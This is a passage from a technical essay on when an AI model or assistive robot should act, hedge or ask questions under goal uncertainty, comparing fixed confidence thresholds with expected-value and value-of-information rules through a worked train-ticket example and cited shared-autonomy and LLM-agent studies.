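In both cases a Leeds ticket is worth −15. The assistant should buy the pass in the first case and nothing in the second, so a rule based only on the 0.50 must get one of them wrong. The pass beats doing nothing when the total probability of the cities it covers exceeds 40/48, or about 0.83. A hedging action is in this sense an ordinary intervention for a broader goal, "she is going to Leeds or York", and it can have its own threshold.

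Philosophers usually cite a medical example from Jackson (1991), *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows for certain that it is not the best drug for John.

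With stipulated payoffs, the case looks like this:

| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| B | +10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| C | −1,000 | +10 | −495 |

Prescribing B is the better choice only if Jill is more than 99.8% sure that it is the cure. At even odds, no threshold for picking between B and C will lead her to the right prescription, A, because A is not an answer to the question "which drug is the cure?"

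This case is another reason not to score an assistant by how often its action turns out to be best. An assistant that always bought the day pass would score 0% but gain 6 per trip, while one that always bought the most likely ticket would score 40% but lose 20 per trip.

Feldman, a philosopher who retells Jackson's case, denies that switching to expected utility answers the complaint that utilitarianism is impractical. Jackson's case doesn't settle that dispute, because it shows which choice is better only once someone has specified the options, probabilities and payoffs. For an assistant, finding the options is often the hard part. A program that lists possible goals and then looks up one action for each will never evaluate the day pass, however well it calculates.

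### How finely the goals are divided

Another weakness of the top-goal rule, even when no new action is available, is that its decision can depend on how the designer divides the goals. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she is going to Leeds. An open ticket, valid on any train, is worth 9 − 4 = +5, and with a threshold of 0.80, the assistant buys it. Now suppose another designer lists morning and afternoon trips to Leeds as separate goals, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40. The evidence is the same and the open ticket is just as useful, but the top probability is now 0.50, so the assistant does nothing.

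The expected value is still 5 (0.50 × 10 + 0.40 × 10 − 0.10 × 40). Splitting a goal divides its probability among the parts, so if the payoffs are the same for each part, the expected value doesn't change. The highest probability of any single goal can only fall or stay the same. Merging goals can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If the designer lists "visit the client" as one goal, its probability is 1, which exceeds any threshold below 1, but the assistant still doesn't know which ticket is needed.

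Some goals vary continuously. Javdani and colleagues mention the spot where a user wants to put an object down and how large a bite of food she wants to cut. Any exact value has a probability of zero, so the top-goal rule can't be applied until somebody decides how to group the values. The coding environment presents the same difficulty, even though its roughly 10^400 possible goals are discrete. Evidence that eliminated all but one in a billion of them would still leave about 10^391. If those were equally likely, the top probability would be far below any usable threshold, even though an edit that helped with most of them might be well worth making.

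In their own system, Javdani and colleagues separate goals from targets. A goal is an object to pick up, and its targets are the hand positions from which the robot could grasp it. The user accepts any of them, so the cost of reaching a goal is the lowest cost of reaching any of its targets. One of their illustrations has 16 hand positions for a single ball. A program that treated each position as a goal could be certain that the user wanted the ball and still assign no goal a probability above 1/16, or about 0.06.

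Goals can also overlap for part of a task. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, studied a robot that helps a person cook one of up to 30 meals. Pancakes and muffins both begin with batter. While the person is mixing it, her actions give little evidence of which one she is making, so a robot that waits for a confident prediction will wait through the whole stage. But because both recipes need batter, the robot can hedge by fetching the flour before it knows which one she is making.

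Overlap between goals also limits how much one move can reveal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found this with their two block shapes, and it also holds for more goals. Suppose three goals have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the person makes a move that is the only good one for the first goal and one of two good ones for each of the others. If the robot assumes she is working alone, the probability of the first goal rises only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.175 + 0.125) = 0.57, so a robot with a threshold of 0.80 would not act.

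If all the goals have the same set of good moves, the probabilities of the goals don't change. In the block-building task, this is true of the first block. The robot can still help by placing the second block on top of the first or beside it, because both shapes need a block in each of those places. This help is useful whatever the probabilities are, including the initial ones.

A list of goals can also be incomplete. Ghose and colleagues give their robot a fixed list of meals in advance. If the person is cooking something else, the robot still divides all its probability among the listed meals, and it may give one of them a high probability. An expected-value calculation over the same list has the same problem, though shared steps reduce it somewhat, since batter may well be useful for a meal that nobody listed.

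### Tests with robot arms

Robotics researchers compared the two approaches in studies with people before language-model assistants existed. In shared autonomy, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds movements. The robot has to infer which object the user is reaching for from how the user moves the joystick.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed choosing the robot's movement by expected cost. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates Q_g(a), the total remaining cost if it makes movement a now and then heads for g as well as it can. It picks the movement with the lowest

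Σ p(g) · Q_g(a).

This is the expected-value rule with costs in place of payoffs and the simplifying assumption that the robot will learn the goal immediately after the current movement. The assumption makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second, but it also means that the robot never moves just to gather information.

In their simplest illustration, the posterior is 50:50 between two objects, but the right decision still depends on where the robot's hand is. If the hand is directly between the objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the robot adds nothing until the user's input favours one side. If the hand is further back, with both objects ahead of it, the robot moves forward because that helps with either. With the objects 30 degrees to either side, for example, going straight ahead initially closes the distance to both at 87% of the hand's speed.

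In the first of the 2017 paper's three experiments, 10 people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with the expected-cost method and once with a confidence-based method. The confidence-based method predicts a single goal and blends its own movement with the user's, giving its own more weight as its confidence rises. People finished faster and moved the joysticks less with the expected-cost method, and both differences were statistically significant. But they leaned towards preferring the confidence-based method, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (confidence-based) to 7 (expected-cost). With so few people, that lean was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with the confidence-based method, and one complained that the expected-cost method seemed to have "a mind of its own".

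The second experiment was harder for users. Javdani and colleagues had 23 people position a fork, held by a robot arm, above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so users had to switch between three modes to move and turn the fork. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, the confidence-based method, the expected-cost method and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

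The confidence-based method assisted for only 31% of the time on average. It first reached its confidence threshold after 29.4 seconds, while the average attempt with the expected-cost method took 18.5 seconds in total. The expected-cost method was significantly faster and more successful than the confidence-based method, and this time people ranked it higher. The confidence-based method did not significantly improve on steering alone in success, time or number of mode switches.

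The reason is a hedging action. Whichever of the three bites she wanted, the user first had to turn the fork so that it pointed down, which took several mode switches and was the most tedious part of the task. The expected-cost method turned the fork straight away, while the confidence-based method waited until the user had done it herself. With the expected-cost method, eight of the 22 people whose results counted never switched modes.

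It would be easy to read this as a direct defeat for the threshold, but the confidence in the first two experiments was not a probability. The formula was

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. An arm far from the plate therefore has no confidence even if the user's movements have made her goal obvious, and an arm that passes close to the wrong bite has a lot. The 29.4 seconds mostly measure how long the fork took to get near the food. A threshold on the actual posterior might have been reached sooner, or later.

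A low threshold might also have done nearly as well in this task. Turning the fork for the likeliest bite is the same movement as turning it for the other two, so a top-goal rule that acted at a probability of 0.35 would have given the same early help. When goals share their early steps, the harm comes from waiting rather than from considering one goal at a time. A low threshold becomes dangerous only when the goals require different steps, as with the Leeds ticket.

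In the third experiment, the confidence measure was a real probability. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two couldn't comfortably work on the same box at once. The confidence-based robot waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's next, then chose a different box and committed to it. The expected-cost robot kept revising its choice as the person moved. A third robot worked through the boxes in a random order.

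Results from the 28 people recruited were mixed. The expected-cost robot never came within 8 centimetres of a person's hand, which counted as a collision, while the confidence-based robot was that close 0.44% of the time. But the whole task took 65.9 seconds with the expected-cost robot, compared with 60.6 seconds with the confidence-based robot and 58.6 with the random-order robot. Neither the times nor the collisions isolate the effect of the decision rule. The confidence-based and random-order robots used a better motion planner, which could have shortened their times, and the confidence-based robot stopped watching the person once it had chosen a box, which could have led to more collisions.

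The top-goal rule checks the wrong probability for this task. It checks whether any one prediction of the person's goal has reached 50%, but the robot needs a box that she is not about to use. If she is equally likely to reach for any of the four boxes, any box the robot picks has a 75% chance of being free. If the probabilities are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, the third box has a 95% chance of being free, but the robot stands still because no prediction has reached 50%. If they are 52%, 46%, 1% and 1%, the robot acts, and the rule allows it to choose the second box, where it has a 46% chance of getting in her way.

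### Averaging payoffs and averaging actions

A hedging action has the best average payoff across the possible goals, but it is not necessarily an average of the actions for each goal. For example, half a ticket to Leeds and half a ticket to York would be useless to a user who wants to go to one of them. Averaging payoffs and averaging actions are easier to confuse with robot arms, because movements can be averaged.

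Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, show how blending a robot's movement with its user's can fail. They used a search program to generate varied simulated situations in which a robot performs badly. In one comparison, the robot and a simulated user had to reach an object behind an obstacle, and the blending method gave the robot's movement a weight of 0.6 and the user's 0.4. If the user heads around the left of the obstacle and the robot around the right, both paths are safe, but their sideways movements largely cancel out when blended. If both move at the same speed, the blended movement has only a fifth of the intended sideways speed but the full forward speed, so it leads into the obstacle.

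The search found many such collisions, even when users made almost no errors. The expected-cost method had almost none, because it treats the user's input as evidence about her goal and then evaluates the movement the arm will actually make. Among the generated situations without a collision, blending took an average of 7.95 seconds and the expected-cost method took 6.70. Those averages come from a search for slow cases, so they don't describe ordinary use.

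This comparison provides no evidence about thresholds, because there was only one possible goal and the robot's confidence was always 1. At that confidence, a more aggressive version of blending would have handed control entirely to the robot and behaved exactly like the expected-cost method.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also found a failure of the expected-cost method. When two bottles stood one behind the other and the user wanted the far one, the robot stopped at the near one, even though the user steered almost perfectly. The cost function assigned a low cost to being close to an object, and the robot used the same function to infer the goal, so as the hand passed the near bottle, the posterior put nearly all the probability on that bottle. Averaging over all the goals doesn't help once the posterior is this concentrated on the wrong one. Removing the term that lowered the cost near an object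 fixed the problem. A real user could also have freed the arm by pushing hard on the joystick.

### Should help shrink when the goal is uncertain?

Recent work on shared autonomy appears to restore a link between confidence and help. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues trained a system called BRACE that uses the probabilities of all the possible goals to set its share of control, from 0 to 1. Twelve people moving a cursor to a target succeeded 98.3% of the time with BRACE and 72.1% without help. BRACE's share started at about 0.28 and rose to about 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Farhadi and colleagues recommend this pattern to other designers and offer a proof that the best amount of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises.

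That conclusion conflicts with the fork example, where the most valuable help came first. The proof assumes what Farhadi and colleagues call expert efficiency, meaning that a little more help adds more value under the true goal than it adds on average over all the goals. Turning the fork doesn't satisfy this assumption, because the turn is equally valuable for every bite. The two values are then equal, the derivative in the proof is zero, and uncertainty gives no reason to hold back. The same is true of the day pass, which is worth +6 at every posterior over the three cities.

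Another problem is that the proof calculates the payoff of helping with each goal as if the robot were steering towards that goal. A robot that doesn't know the goal can't do this, since it has to make one movement whatever the goal turns out to be. In the ticket example, the same calculation would credit the assistant with a Leeds ticket if the user is going to Leeds and a York ticket if she is going to York.

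BRACE's behaviour in the experiment is weak support for the theorem, because the training reward already favours late help. The reward penalizes assistance far from any target, explicitly to discourage premature help, and penalizes the robot's share of control everywhere. Near a target, it rewards assistance in proportion to the probability of the most likely target. A system trained on that reward would learn to give little help at first even if early help were useful to the person. Penalizing the robot's share of control may be justified if people dislike being steered, but then the low starting share reflects a penalty that the designers chose.

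A second theorem concerns the gain from using all the probabilities instead of only the likeliest goal. Farhadi and colleagues show that there is no gain if every goal calls for the same share of control, and that the gain grows with the square of the differences between goals. The direction is right, but the formula in their appendix is too generous. Suppose the best share is 0 under one goal, with probability 0.6, and 1 under another, with probability 0.4, and the loss is half the square of the error. The possible choices compare as follows:

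| Choice | Share of control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the likeliest goal | 0 | 0.20 |
| Use both probabilities | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Know the goal | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Using both probabilities saves 0.08. The formula gives 0.20, which is what the robot would save if it knew the goal. An intermediate share is a good hedge here because the loss rises smoothly on both sides of the best value. If there were an obstacle in the middle, the same compromise could be the worst choice.

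Farhadi and colleagues' comparison of BRACE with a "MAP" baseline measures the benefit of continued learning rather than this gain. "MAP" normally means acting on the single likeliest goal, but their baseline, like BRACE, passed its goal probabilities to the part of the system that chose the share of control. The difference was that BRACE's goal inference kept learning from the results of its assistance, while the baseline's stayed fixed after initial training. In a simulated maze with many targets, they report that BRACE's advantage grew with uncertainty. Success improved by 1.1% when uncertainty was low, by 4.3% when it was high, and by 13.1% in scenes with several targets. In another test, replacing the probabilities with a uniform list cut success by 7.4% and lengthened the task by 26.9%. That shows the value of having some information about the goal, but a system that knew only the likeliest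 goal would also have some.

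## What changes when the assistant can gather evidence first?

The break-even probability c/(b + c) compares acting now with never acting. But an assistant that doesn't book the ticket this morning can usually still book it this afternoon, when it may know more. Tang and colleagues' model includes this option to observe further and step in later in the value of silence. If new evidence could change the decision, the option makes waiting better than never acting, so acting now has to beat a better alternative. A threshold of 0.80 then makes the assistant book too early. It can also make the assistant give up too early, because at a posterior of 0.60 the best choice may be to look for more evidence.

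### The value of information

The value of information is the amount by which the expected value of the best decision rises if the assistant sees some evidence first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for language-model agents. Write V(p) for the expected value of the best action at posterior p. Each possible answer y to a question has a probability P(y) and would move the posterior to a new value, p_y. Then

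value of information = Σ P(y) · V(p_y) − V(p),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The assistant should ask if the result is larger than the cost of asking.

Before subtracting that cost, the value of information is never negative. The possible new posteriors average out to the old one, so the expected value of any fixed action, averaged over the possible answers, stays the same. Being free to choose a different action after each answer can raise the assistant's expected value but can't lower it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove this for questions that change only what the assistant knows, not its available actions or their payoffs.

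If the same action would be best whatever the answer, the value of information is zero. Tang and colleagues add an exception for questions that ask for permission. An assistant that is 99% sure its user wants a ticket, but has no permission to use her card, can gain a lot by asking, even if the answer barely changes its estimate of what she wants.

### One signal before booking

Suppose the organizer of Thursday's meeting will publish a list of who is coming in person. The list is right 90% of the time, whether or not the principal wants a ticket. Waiting for it lowers the payoff by 0.5. A wanted booking is still worth +10 and an unwanted one −40, and the assistant's posterior is 0.85.

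- Booking now is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = +2.5.
- The list includes her with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. The posterior then rises to 0.765/0.78 = 0.98, and booking is worth about +9.04.
- The list leaves her out with probability 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.22. The posterior then falls to 0.085/0.22 = 0.39, and booking is worth about −20.7, so the assistant should do nothing, which is worth 0.
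- Waiting is therefore worth 0.78 × 9.04 + 0.22 × 0 − 0.5 = +6.55.

The assistant should wait, even though 0.85 is above the old threshold of 0.80. The value of information is 7.05 − 2.5 = 4.55, and all of it comes from the 22% chance that she is not on the list, in which case the assistant avoids a booking worth −20.7. If the assistant would book whatever the list showed, waiting would gain nothing and lose 0.5.

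The same steps work for any posterior p. If the assistant books only when the list includes her, waiting is worth

0.9p × 10 − 0.1(1 − p) × 40 − 0.5 = 13p − 4.5.

Booking now is worth 50p − 40. Booking and waiting are worth the same at p = 35.5/37, or about 0.96. Waiting and dropping the matter are worth the same at p = 4.5/13, or about 0.35. The assistant should therefore book when p is above 0.96, wait when it is between 0.35 and 0.96, and drop the matter when it is below 0.35.

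These formulas assume that the list can change the decision, which is true only for posteriors between 0.31 and 0.97. Below 0.31, even a positive signal would leave the posterior under 0.80, and above 0.97, even a negative signal would leave it over 0.80. Both cutoffs fall between 0.31 and 0.97, so the assumption holds at each of them.

Pauker and Kassirer published thresholds of this kind for medical tests in 1980. Write r for the probability that the signal is right and k for its cost. If the signal is equally reliable in both states, the thresholds are:

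- wait rather than drop the matter above [(1 − r)c + k] / [(1 − r)c + rb]
- act now rather than wait above [rc − k] / [rc + (1 − r)b]

Increasing the harm of an unwanted ticket now raises the cutoff between doing nothing and asking, which it did not affect when asking had fixed payoffs. If that harm were 190, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.35 to 0.70 and the upper one from 0.96 to 0.99. The assistant will sometimes book on a false signal, so the signal is less useful when an unwanted ticket does more harm.

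The rule is simpler when the stakes are equal. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses an assistant that can accept something, reject it, or ask the user about it. Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting each incur a loss of 1, and the user's answer is equally likely to be wrong whichever choice is correct. Under these assumptions, a fixed confidence threshold for asking is exactly right. The assistant should ask when its own probability of error exceeds the loss from asking plus the probability of a wrong answer. If asking incurs a loss of 0.05 and answers are wrong 10% of the time, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.85.

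Acting can also gather evidence if the user can correct the result. Suppose the principal sees every booking at once and can cancel an unwanted one at a total cost of 3. At a 0.85 probability that the booking is wanted, booking now is worth 8.5 − 0.45 = +8.05. Booking would still be worthwhile even if the list left her out, so the list has no value and the assistant should not wait for it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that earlier work on clarifying questions usually assumes the conversation ends once the assistant acts, which leaves out this option.

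### Repeated signals and Wald's test

An assistant can often collect evidence one piece at a time. Abraham Wald studied this problem in the 1940s for quality control, where an inspector tests items until he has enough evidence to accept or reject a batch. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the inspector keeps sampling while the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses lies between two fixed numbers. For a given prior, these two numbers correspond to two fixed cutoffs on the posterior.

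The cutoffs stay fixed if there are two hypotheses, the observations are independent given the true hypothesis, each observation carries the same penalty, and there is no limit on their number. An assistant with a posterior of 0.70 after ten observations then faces the same decision problem as one that starts at 0.70. The penalties for the first ten observations can't be undone, and the next observation is equally informative for both assistants, so the best decision is the same.

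A deadline breaks this argument because the number of remaining observations matters too. For the ticket, suppose that every signal is right 90% of the time and costs 0.5. Working backwards from the last signal gives these cutoffs:

| Signals still available | Drop the matter below | Book above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.959 |
| Two | 0.12 | 0.980 |
| No limit | 0.08 | 0.982 |

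As the deadline approaches, the two cutoffs move closer together until they meet at c/(b + c), so the simple formula is right for the last possible moment. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) proves a similar result for tests with a maximum number of samples, where the best stopping point depends on both the likelihood ratio and the number of samples taken so far.

The table also shows that a high threshold doesn't have to mean that the designer considers mistakes extremely harmful. Under the simple formula, a designer who picks 0.98 is treating an unwanted booking as 49 times as bad as a wanted one is good. In the table, the ratio is only 4, and the threshold is high because the assistant loses little by gathering more evidence before it acts.

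An assistant that looks only one signal ahead can give up too soon. At a posterior of 0.20, a positive signal would raise the probability to 0.69, which is still too low to book, so a single signal has no value. If two signals are available, the assistant should gather the first and continue only if it is positive. This plan has an expected value of about +0.67, compared with 0 for dropping the matter.

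The cutoffs can also change without a deadline. *Time-varying decision boundaries* considers a decision-maker who faces a mix of easy and hard decisions, can't tell which kind the current one is, and wants the highest reward per unit of time. If some decisions come with uninformative evidence, the amount of evidence required before choosing must eventually fall to zero. After a long run of conflicting signals, the evidence is probably useless, and waiting for more would waste time. An assistant that doesn't know how reliable its signals are has the same reason to require less evidence as conflicting signals accumulate.

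### Several goals

With three or more hypotheses, a cutoff on the largest posterior is in general not the best stopping rule, even without a deadline. Suppose again that the principal is visiting a client in Leeds, York or Hull, with no day pass on sale. The assistant can ask yes-or-no questions that she answers truthfully, but she is busy, and each one costs 7. Compare two posteriors:

- Leeds 0.50, York 0.50: asking whether she is going to Leeds settles the matter. The assistant can then buy the right ticket, so asking is worth 10 − 7 = +3.
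- Leeds 0.50, York 0.25, Hull 0.25: half the time the answer is yes, and the ticket is worth 10. Otherwise York and Hull are equally likely, and a second question is worth +3. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 − 7 = −0.5. Starting with York or Hull is worse.

In both cases, the largest posterior is 0.50 and buying a Leeds ticket straight away is worth −15, but the assistant should ask in the first case and drop the matter in the second.

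*Optimal sequential multiple hypothesis tests* (2008) gives the general rule, which is to stop when the expected loss from deciding now is no greater than the cost of another observation plus the expected loss from continuing optimally. The expected loss from continuing is hard to calculate because it depends on every later decision. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* approximates the best stopping boundaries for choices among several options and finds that they are complex, nonlinear functions of all the probabilities. The boundaries can also shift over time when the options have different values. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* reports that Tajima and colleagues found this for three options.

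### Asking when entropy is high

Many language-model agents follow a simpler rule, gathering information whenever their uncertainty is above a cutoff. They often measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that can get missing information by asking the user or by looking it up. For example, only the user knows what she means by a "later" flight, but the agent can look up her ticket number. In 19,022 decision steps from simulated customer-service conversations, 89.1% of the cases of uncertainty concerned facts the agent could find or check without asking the user.

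At each step, their system proposes five interpretations of what the user wants. It then estimates a probability for each possible next action under each interpretation. The entropy of the averaged probabilities splits exactly into two parts:

- disagreement, which is high when different interpretations call for different actions
- remaining uncertainty, which is the average entropy within a single interpretation

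If disagreement exceeds 0.25, the agent asks the user. If not, but the remaining uncertainty exceeds 0.20, it checks the facts with its tools. Otherwise, it acts. It considers asking the user first because the facts worth checking may depend on what she wants.

On τ-bench, a set of retail and airline service tasks, the agent completed 28.17% of tasks, compared with 23.60% for the best earlier method and 17.40% for the same agent without help. It also took fewer steps than either. Only part of that gain comes from the cutoffs, because success was still 25.75% when Li and colleagues instead prompted a language model to choose between asking, checking and acting. The gap between the cutoffs and the prompt is about four of the 115 retail tasks and less than one of the 50 airline tasks, which is weak evidence that choosing by entropy works better than prompting.

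Measuring entropy over actions avoids some pointless questions. If an open ticket suits both a morning and an afternoon trip, the two interpretations lead to the same booking and add no entropy. But this entropy doesn't depend on payoffs, so the assistant may ask when the answer matters little and fail to ask when it matters a lot.

Suppose four of the five interpretations call for booking a ticket and one for doing nothing, all with certainty. Disagreement is then 0.50 in natural logarithms, so the agent asks. If 0.80 is the correct probability that she wants the ticket, the value of a truthful answer depends on the fare:

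| Cost of an unwanted ticket | Best decision now | Value with the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (refundable) | +7 | +8 | 1 |
| 40 (non-refundable) | 0 | +8 | 8 |

If asking a question reduces the payoff by 2, the agent should ask before booking the non-refundable ticket but book the refundable one without asking, even though the entropy is the same in both cases.

Now suppose there is a 3% chance that the ticket is unwanted, and that an unwanted ticket would make the rent payment fail, at a cost of 500. The total entropy is only 0.13, so neither part can reach its cutoff, and the agent books. The booking has an expected value of 9.7 − 15 = −5.3. (In customer service, company rules that require the user's confirmation before certain changes may catch some of these errors.)

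Entropy also doesn't depend on which possibility is more likely, so it is the same at posteriors of 0.10 and 0.90. With a single signal available, the assistant should wait for it at 0.90, where waiting is worth 7.2 and booking is worth 5, but not at 0.10, where even a positive signal would raise the posterior to only 0.50.

Tuning the cutoffs doesn't make them account for the stakes. Li and colleagues chose theirs to reproduce labels on 240 decision steps. The labels record whether the agent was uncertain and about what, but not whether resolving the uncertainty was worth asking a question. The cutoffs also depend on the model. For another model, GLM-4-32B, the same procedure gave 0.20 and 0.08, and switching to those cutoffs raised success from 33.26% to 37.00%.

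### Computing what a question is worth

Other agents estimate the value of each question. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAGE-Agent. Its possibilities are complete commands to a tool, such as a flight booking with every field filled in, and the value of a question is the expected rise in the probability of the most likely command. If the probabilities are 0.40 for Leeds, 0.35 for York and 0.25 for Hull, asking "Which city?" raises the top probability from 0.40 to 1, so it is worth 0.60. Asking only "Is it Leeds?" would let the agent choose the right city 75% of the time, so it is worth 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35.

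SAGE-Agent subtracts a penalty from a question's score if it has already asked about the same detail. It stops asking when its top probability passes an execution threshold, when it runs out of questions, or when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the top probability.

SAGE-Agent, using GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, got 59.7% of the tool commands right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The strongest alternative got 55.7% with 2.56 questions, and a method that chooses questions by entropy got 45.6% with 3.42. The entropy method also generates its possibilities differently, so its gap with SAGE-Agent doesn't isolate the effect of valuing questions. SAGE-Agent asked 1.08 questions per task even when the request contained everything it needed, probably in part because the first question about any detail carries no penalty.

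SAGE-Agent completed only 21.13% of tasks in Li and colleagues' tests, but that doesn't show that entropy is the better measure, because SAGE-Agent can only question the user and most of the missing information was elsewhere.

SAGE-Agent computes a value of information, but it uses a payoff of 1 for a right command and 0 for a wrong one, so it ignores the stakes, as entropy does. If the two possible commands are booking and not booking, and booking has a posterior of 0.85, the list of attendees would raise the expected top probability from 0.85 to 0.90. The list therefore scores 0.05, which is below the cutoff of a tenth of 0.85, and SAGE-Agent would book without checking it. With the actual payoffs, the list is worth 4.55, and checking it lowers the payoff by only 0.5.

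*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out part of the stakes. Its household agents score every action, including a message to a partner, as the probability of an assumed situation times the progress the action would bring in that situation, minus the time or effort it takes. If the assumption is false, the gain counts as zero, so the score doesn't include losses like the 40 from an unwanted ticket.

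Nguyen-Hien and colleagues offer the closest comparison between entropy-based and value-based questioning. Their system, REVOIR, simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, updates its probabilities and estimates how good its final response would be. The entropy-based alternative uses the same kind of probabilities but keeps asking until their entropy falls below a cutoff tuned in advance.

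On ambiguous factual questions, with a small Llama model and a simulated user, REVOIR scored 0.537 for correctness after an average of 1.94 questions, while the entropy cutoff scored 0.522 after 3.86 questions. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the right answer scored only 0.619, so the difference in correctness is modest, but the reduction in questions is clearer. When the user could correct a wrong answer, the entropy cutoff needed about 12 questions and corrections per conversation, and REVOIR needed two to four.

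Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that reducing entropy is a special case of their method, in which the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the user's true intent. Choosing questions to reduce entropy therefore maximizes an expected value, but the payoff is for being certain rather than for helping the user.

Dong and colleagues varied the stakes. Their agents asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's illness, worth 10. In their example, each question deducts 0.05 points. A rule that stops at 90% confidence asks 17 questions about the animal, although the agent had the right answer after eight. With the patient, the rule stops after nine questions and gives the wrong diagnosis. The value-based method stops after eight questions about the animal, but asks 13 about the patient and gives the correct diagnosis.

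The averages don't show the same pattern. At that cost, the value-based method asked more questions than the 90% rule in both tasks with GPT-4.1, and fewer in both with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It still earned more in total with each model. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions they tested.

It failed when the penalty for asking was high. With 0.20 deducted per question, it scored −0.96 with Gemini, while never asking scored 0. With accurate probabilities, a method that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse on average than acting immediately. The loss therefore suggests that the model overestimated what it would learn, and Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were poorly calibrated for the medical cases.

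*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores questions by turning each task into an optimization problem with some facts missing. A solver computes exactly how much each fact could change the best decision, so the score doesn't rely on a model's own estimate. This test can catch an agent that asks about something uncertain but irrelevant to the decision, which labels for uncertainty alone can't do.

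## How much is lost when the threshold or the probability is wrong?

A designer rarely knows the payoffs exactly, and a language model's probabilities can be far from the truth. The harm to the user depends on how often these errors change the assistant's decision and how much worse each changed decision is.

### A threshold in the wrong place

With one goal, two actions and constant stakes, the expected advantage of acting is (b + c) · (p − p*). Suppose the designer uses a threshold t instead of p*. If p is above both numbers or below both, the decision is the same and nothing is lost. If p lies between them, the assistant takes the worse action and loses

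(b + c) · |p − p*|.

For the train ticket, b + c is 50 and p* is 0.80. An assistant with a threshold of 0.90 does nothing at a posterior of 0.85 and forgoes an expected gain of 2.5. An assistant with a threshold of 0.50 books the ticket at a posterior of 0.55 and takes an expected loss of 12.5.

The average loss depends on how often each posterior p occurs. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the best rule earns an average of 25 × (1 − 0.80)² = 1.0 per decision, and using a threshold of t instead of 0.80 reduces that average by 25 × (t − 0.80)².

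| Threshold t | Average loss | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the principal would be better off with an assistant that never helped. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, small errors cause little loss. Large errors can do more harm when the threshold is too low than when it is too high. If it is too high, every booking still has a positive expected value, so the assistant can't do worse than never booking. If it is too low, the assistant can do worse than that, and one that always books loses 15 per decision on average.

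The same is true of errors in the payoffs. A designer who puts the loss from an unwanted ticket at 80 instead of 40 will set the threshold at 0.89 and lose 0.20 per decision. One who puts it at 20 will set the threshold at 0.67 and lose 0.44 per decision.

Real posteriors are seldom spread evenly. If most of them lie far from the threshold, as in Probabl's card-fraud data, even a large error in t loses little. In contrast, a threshold of 0.95 stops the assistant that sees both the timetable and the message to the colleague from ever booking. This loses 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 per decision, which is all the assistant could have gained.

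### Stakes that are only roughly constant

If the stakes are nearly constant, a fixed threshold loses little, and there is a simple limit on the loss.

Let m(s) be the designer's constant-stakes model, which equals b in every state where the goal is present and −c in every other state. Suppose the true advantage of acting, d(s), is always within e of m(s). Let M and D be the averages of m and d over the posterior.

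- The threshold c/(b + c) leads the assistant to act exactly when M is positive.
- Acting is actually better when D is positive.
- Since d and m differ by at most e in every state, their averages differ by at most e.

If the assistant chooses wrongly, zero lies between M and D or at M itself. The loss is |D|, which is no larger than the distance between M and D, and so is at most e. This bound holds at every posterior, so it also holds on average, whatever evidence the assistant sees.

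The limit can be well above the largest possible loss. In the hidden-fares example, an unwanted ticket costs either 5 or 40. A designer who uses the midpoint, 22.5, gets a threshold of 0.69 and an e of 17.5, which is more than a wanted ticket is worth. But the model is wrong only in the unwanted states, so M and D differ by at most (1 − p) × 17.5. The largest possible loss occurs right at the threshold and is 0.31 × 17.5, or about 5.4.

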